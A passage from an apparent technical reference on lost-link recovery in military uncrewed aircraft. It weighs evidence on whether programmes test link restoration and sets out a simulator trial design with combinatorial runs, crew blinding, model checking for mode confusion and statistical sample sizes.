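The binding rules lend some support to the first explanation, because a programme could apparently comply with them without restoring a single link. The case study also supports it, since the ambiguous handovers remained after the mandatory safety processes. The accidents support it too. In March 2016, the Predator crew had no checklist for a frozen console and a lost link together. If anyone had tested that combination, the checklists did not include what they learned.

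Before the Kanoya crash, Reaper crews already had two standard ways to protect the aircraft from a returning link, so the Air Force knew about the danger, whether from tests, design documents or experience.

Militaries also have good reasons to keep recovery times secret. If an enemy knew that crews needed two minutes to regain control, it could jam the link briefly every two minutes instead of continuously. The guidebook says that security and classification can conflict with sharing test data.

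The manual also warns government testers that companies may claim key data are proprietary and refuse to share them. The military can still use classified results to train crews, but if a contractor holds the results, even the government's own testers may not know what happened. The manual tries to prevent this by having test organisations help shape contracts so that they get access to the developer's models and safety documents.

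The absence of a published result is weak evidence for either explanation. Suppose the two are equally likely at first, and that 90 per cent of programmes that test reacquisition publish nothing about it. Programmes that do not test it have nothing to publish. The probability that a programme with no published result has never tested reacquisition is then:

0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

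The silence has raised the probability only from 50 to 53 per cent.

A test plan would be far more informative. Suppose test plans omit the link's return in 95 per cent of programmes that never test it, but in only 10 per cent of those that do. Finding a plan that omits it would then raise the probability that the programme never tests it from 50 to about 90 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a test plan would still be more informative as long as secrecy is common and test plans are reasonably complete.

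Such plans should exist, because the manual requires a programme's test strategy to explain how it will evaluate system safety and how people and machines work together. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes and others the office oversees. An official with access could check whether each plan includes the return of a link, whether the test continues until the operator has confirmed control, and what counts as a pass. The department could publish those answers without revealing how well any vehicle performed.

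The history of design changes would also help show whether programmes test reacquisition. A change to reconnection rules or checklists that resulted from a test would be evidence of such testing, but neglect is more likely if every change followed a crash. Accident boards could add to this evidence by recording whether anyone had tested the sequence that destroyed the aircraft. For Kanoya, that would mean finding out whether a test team had ever restored the link during a lost-link climb with the pilot's throttle at idle.

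## Designing a trial of link restoration

The trial described here starts when the signal comes back. The US military's test rules do not specifically require a trial to start at that point. The design is original to this reference and is not an official standard, but it draws on published methods. Combinatorial testing picks a small set of informative test runs. Model checking uses a computer to search a simplified description of a system for problems. In human-in-the-loop simulation, real operators control a simulated vehicle.

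Researchers have already used simulation to study lost links. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, assessed procedures for large uncrewed aircraft in a simulated airspace. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, investigated how long air traffic controllers need to respond when an aircraft loses its link. A restoration trial could use similar equipment, but it would time the vehicle's crew, starting when the link is restored.

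### When the clock starts and stops

Timing starts when the test team makes either channel available again, whether or not a picture appears. A vehicle that has switched off its transmitters, as the Reaper did in May 2017, will not send a picture. If timing started when the picture appeared, the team would record no restoration and therefore no failure.

The run succeeds when four conditions have held together for, say, one minute:

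- The crew have named the vehicle's mode correctly.
- Their controls match what the vehicle is doing.
- They have sent a command and confirmed that the vehicle carried it out.
- The vehicle is in stable flight or motion, with enough fuel and room to continue.

If only one channel returns, the crew cannot meet all four conditions, so the team restores the other channel after a varying delay and records the time from each channel's return. Until the second channel returns, the crew only have to keep the vehicle safe, for example by muting the command link so that the vehicle follows a sound stored plan.

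A run fails if the vehicle gets into danger, obeys an old order or makes a change the crew did not intend. It also fails if the crew exceed a time limit, if a safety pilot has to step in, or if the crew announce that they have control when one of the four conditions is false. The last rule catches crews who misunderstand the vehicle but avoid the other failures by luck.

### Four factors and nine runs

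The trial varies four things.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Outage length | Short (about 15 seconds), medium (about 10 minutes), long (about an hour) |
| Pattern of return | Both channels, command link only, return link only |
| Operator's controls | Matched to what the vehicle is doing, or mismatched |
| Stored plan on the vehicle | Current or stale |

A trial could, for example, restore the link after 15 seconds, 10 minutes or an hour. After 15 seconds the crew are still reacting to the loss, after 10 minutes the vehicle is following its stored plan, and after an hour it may have too little fuel for the original mission.

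These levels make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, but a team can learn a lot from testing fewer. Most software failures depend on one setting or on a few settings acting together (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*), so a team can start by testing every pair of levels.

There are 37 such pairs. Nine of them combine an outage length with a pattern of return, and each run can cover only one of those nine, so the trial needs at least nine runs. The following nine runs cover all 37 pairs.

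| Run | Outage | What returns | Controls | Stored plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Both channels | Mismatched | Current |
| 2 | Short | Command link only | Matched | Current |
| 3 | Short | Return link only | Mismatched | Stale |
| 4 | Medium | Both channels | Matched | Current |
| 5 | Medium | Command link only | Mismatched | Current |
| 6 | Medium | Return link only | Matched | Stale |
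| 7 | Long | Both channels | Mismatched | Stale |
| 8 | Long | Command link only | Matched | Stale |
| 9 | Long | Return link only | Matched | Current |

Some of the 27 missing combinations matter. For example, no run restores the command link alone when the controls are mismatched and the plan is stale. A crew in that position has no safe default, because the vehicle responds to the mismatched controls if they do nothing and follows the stale plan if they mute the link. The team can fix this by adding a second run for each existing one, with the same outage and pattern of return but the other two settings reversed. The resulting 18 runs cover every combination of levels for any three settings.

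Kuhn and colleagues report that single values triggered 67 per cent of failures in a NASA database application. Testing every pair of values would have caught 93 per cent, and testing every three-way combination would have caught 98 per cent. They warn that testing pairs can miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more, which is too many for mission-critical software. Their data describe software, and a crew's confusion may depend on more factors, so the 18 runs are a better minimum for a simulator.

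Adding a factor doesn't always require more runs. The team might also vary whether the pilot was flying by hand before the outage, which affects how a Reaper responds when its link returns. This doubles the full matrix to 72 combinations, but the same nine runs still cover every pair of settings if the pilot flies by hand in runs 1, 6 and 8.

The matrix does not control the order of events. Suppose the command link returns, the picture returns, the pilot switches consoles and the pilot moves the throttle. These four events can happen in 24 orders, but Kuhn and colleagues show that six tests can cover every order of any three of them. Testers of a mission-critical system in which the order of connecting devices mattered used this method to cut about 7,000 valid orders to 19 tests.

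### The accidents as test runs

Three of the nine runs resemble the accidents of 2006, 2016 and 2017.

| Accident | Closest run | What the test team would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Nogales, April 2006 | 1 | The pilot takes over on the second console and the engine stops |
| Predator, March 2016 | 5 | The aircraft leaves its stored route and descends while the crew report that it is flying home |
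| Reaper, May 2017 | 7 | The team makes both channels available, but no picture appears |

Each run would expose the fault only if the team copied the right details. Nogales involved no outage before the handover, so run 1 would need a console switch and the real lever that controlled both the camera's iris and the fuel. A station with only a throttle would not reproduce the problem. Run 7 would need a stale plan that a mission crew had left on board, including its instruction to turn off the transmitters. A plan with only the wrong altitude would not reproduce the loss of the picture.

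The design predictably catches these faults, because its factors came from the accidents, but it would have missed others. The Reaper with the wrongly calibrated throttle in December 2012 flew normally for an hour after handover, so it could have passed a test that ended after one stable minute.

The Predator that the U.S. Air Force lost in January 2016 had a corrupted emergency mission, which fits neither the "current" nor the "stale" level. Adding "corrupted" as a third level would raise the total to 54 combinations, but nine rearranged runs could still cover every pair of levels.

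### What to measure

| Measure | How the team obtains it |
|---|---|
| Time to name the mode correctly | Compare the crew's spoken answer with the vehicle's log |
| Unintended change at the first command | Compare the vehicle's movement with what the crew meant to order |
| Old commands accepted | Give numbered orders before or during the outage and look for them in the log afterwards |
| Conflicting inputs | Count the times the crew and the onboard software, or two stations, order different things |
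| Time to stable control | Time the run from the first restored channel until all four conditions hold, then check that they last |

Asking a crew to name the mode may prompt them to check it. The team could ask in only half the runs and compare how often crews make mistakes with and without the question. If crews make more mistakes without it, the question is helping, and the results from runs that include it are too optimistic.

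The team also has to include runs in which the crew never regains control. Suppose nine crews each regain control in two minutes and the tenth loses its vehicle. The average time among successful crews is two minutes, which leaves out the lost vehicle. The team should report the share of crews that regained control within the time limit and count the rest as failures rather than missing data.

### What the crew must not know

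A crew that expects the link back at 10:15 will be watching the mode display before then. If someone had told the crew in March 2016 that they were about to test a command link without a picture, they would probably have muted the link or checked the throttle.

Crews can agree in advance to link disturbances without learning the schedule. The team should vary each outage around its target length, so that a medium outage might last eight minutes or twelve. It should also include some sessions with no outage and some in which the link stays down until the session ends. The staff who brief the crew should not know the schedule either, since they could give it away.

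The controls need to become mismatched naturally, because the crew would notice if a technician reached across and moved the throttle lever. The team could start the outage during a descent, when the throttle is near idle, and have the stored plan order a climb. The vehicle must also hold the stale plan while the station shows a newer one, because a crew that sees the old plan will replace it.

On live flights, a safety pilot has to know the schedule but should work from another room and speak only to prevent an accident. An instructor sitting beside the crew could create the same doubt about who was in charge that hampered the crew in March 2016.

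### Searching for mode confusion by computer

Before a simulator trial, a computer can search for situations in which the operator's understanding of the vehicle would differ from its actual state. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes the method. An analyst writes down the system's states and the rules for moving between them, then does the same for the system as an operator might reasonably believe it works. A program runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and, if they ever differ, prints the sequence that led there.

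Rushby's example came from a NASA simulator study with airline crews. A captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot entered its levelling-off mode, which also disarmed the setting that limited the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which cancelled the levelling-off. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled at about 5,500 after the captain intervened.

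The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed, and the program found a new mismatch. When he corrected that, it found another. He did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so the example only demonstrates the method.

A similar search works for link restoration. Suppose the vehicle obeys the controls whenever the command link works, but the operator believes that it obeys them whenever there is a picture and otherwise flies its stored plan. The belief is right when the command link and the return link, which carries the picture, are both working or have both failed, and wrong when only one works. If both are working at the start, the program finds a disagreement after one event, the failure of the return link. The crew in March 2016 reached the same state through a longer sequence of events.

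The analyst can then test a remedy, such as a light that shows when the station is transmitting. If the operator assumes that the vehicle is obeying whenever the light is on, this corrects the mistake of March 2016. But the operator will be wrong if both channels fail while the transmitter is still on, because the vehicle will be flying its stored plan. This new mistake is usually safer, since an operator who expects the vehicle to obey has a reason to keep the levers in a safe position.

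The program can also check whether one event has two possible outcomes. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 23 transitions with this kind of problem, caused by three major ambiguities. They also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for showing the driver the system's state.

Model checking covers every sequence in the description, but it doesn't account for stress or for faults that the analyst left out. Rushby presents it as an addition to trials with people, who behave more realistically but can try only a small fraction of the possibilities. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines it with simulated pilots for the same reason. For link restoration, the sequences the program prints would make good extra runs for the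 simulator.

### How many clean runs are enough

Nine runs can reveal a fault, but they cannot show that failures are rare. If a crew fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that reduces this chance to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
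|---|---|
| 9 | 28 per cent |
| 36 | 8.0 per cent |
| 59 | Just under 5 per cent |
| 299 | Just under 1 per cent |

If one run fails, 59 runs are no longer enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. A team that allows for one failure needs 93. The team must choose the number of runs before it starts, or it could keep adding runs until the result looked good.

Spreading 59 runs over the whole matrix would support a claim about the average failure rate but could hide one dangerous combination. Suppose crews fail half the time in one combination and never in the other 35. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 72, and a team that picks a combination at random for each run has a 44 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 59 runs.

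The team needs 36 × 59 = 2,124 clean runs to support a rate below 5 per cent in each combination. No programme is likely to fly that many, which is the main reason to use a simulator and save live flights for checking the simulator.

The runs also have to be independent. A crew that repeated the same combination 59 times would learn how to handle it, and its last runs would show little about a crew meeting the problem for the first time. A better design would have 59 crews each fly every combination once, in random order. Crews would still learn from one combination to the next, so the team should check whether early runs fail more often than late ones.

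### Cost, danger and realism

With the example outage lengths, the full trial would take about 1,360 hours, made up of about 830 hours of outages and 15 minutes per run for preparation and recovery. If an hour with a crew and staff cost $5,000, an invented figure, the trial would cost $6.8 million. The Reaper lost at Kanoya was worth more than three times that, so the trial would pay for itself if it had about a one in three chance of preventing one such crash.

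A programme that cannot do all of this could test the 18 combinations first. It could also avoid most of the waiting by bringing in a new crew near the end of each long outage. Crews sometimes take over during an outage, but a new crew has no outdated picture of the situation that could mislead it, so these runs would not replace all those with the original crew.

Live runs put the vehicle at risk, so a team might limit them to the five with matched controls. Those five cover 23 of the 37 pairs, but none of the eight that involve mismatched controls. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, describes how to measure coverage when a full set of tests is impractical. Publishing this count would make the gap obvious. The team could fill part of the gap by flying high with a small mismatch, such as a throttle set slightly too low.

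The hardest objection to answer is that simulated links are unrealistically simple. A simulator may just switch a channel on or off, whereas a real one cuts in and out, delivers commands late or picks up another aircraft's video. The team can reduce this problem by replaying recorded outages and by using the real control station and radios, with equipment between them that interrupts the signal.

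Three fixed outage lengths could also miss the worst moment for the link to return, such as the few seconds after lift-off at Kanoya. To find that moment, the trial could use the method in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), which combines a matrix of fixed settings with a computer search through continuous settings for values that cause a failure. The search would vary the exact second at which the link returns, using a modelled pilot, and real crews would then fly the worst cases.

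Live flights can test the simulator. Before each flight, the team should write down what the simulator predicts about the vehicle's mode, its first movement and the order in which the channels recover. Nine flights are too few to confirm a failure rate, but one wrong prediction can reveal a feature of the link that the simulator lacks. The team should then correct the simulator and repeat every run that the error could have affected.
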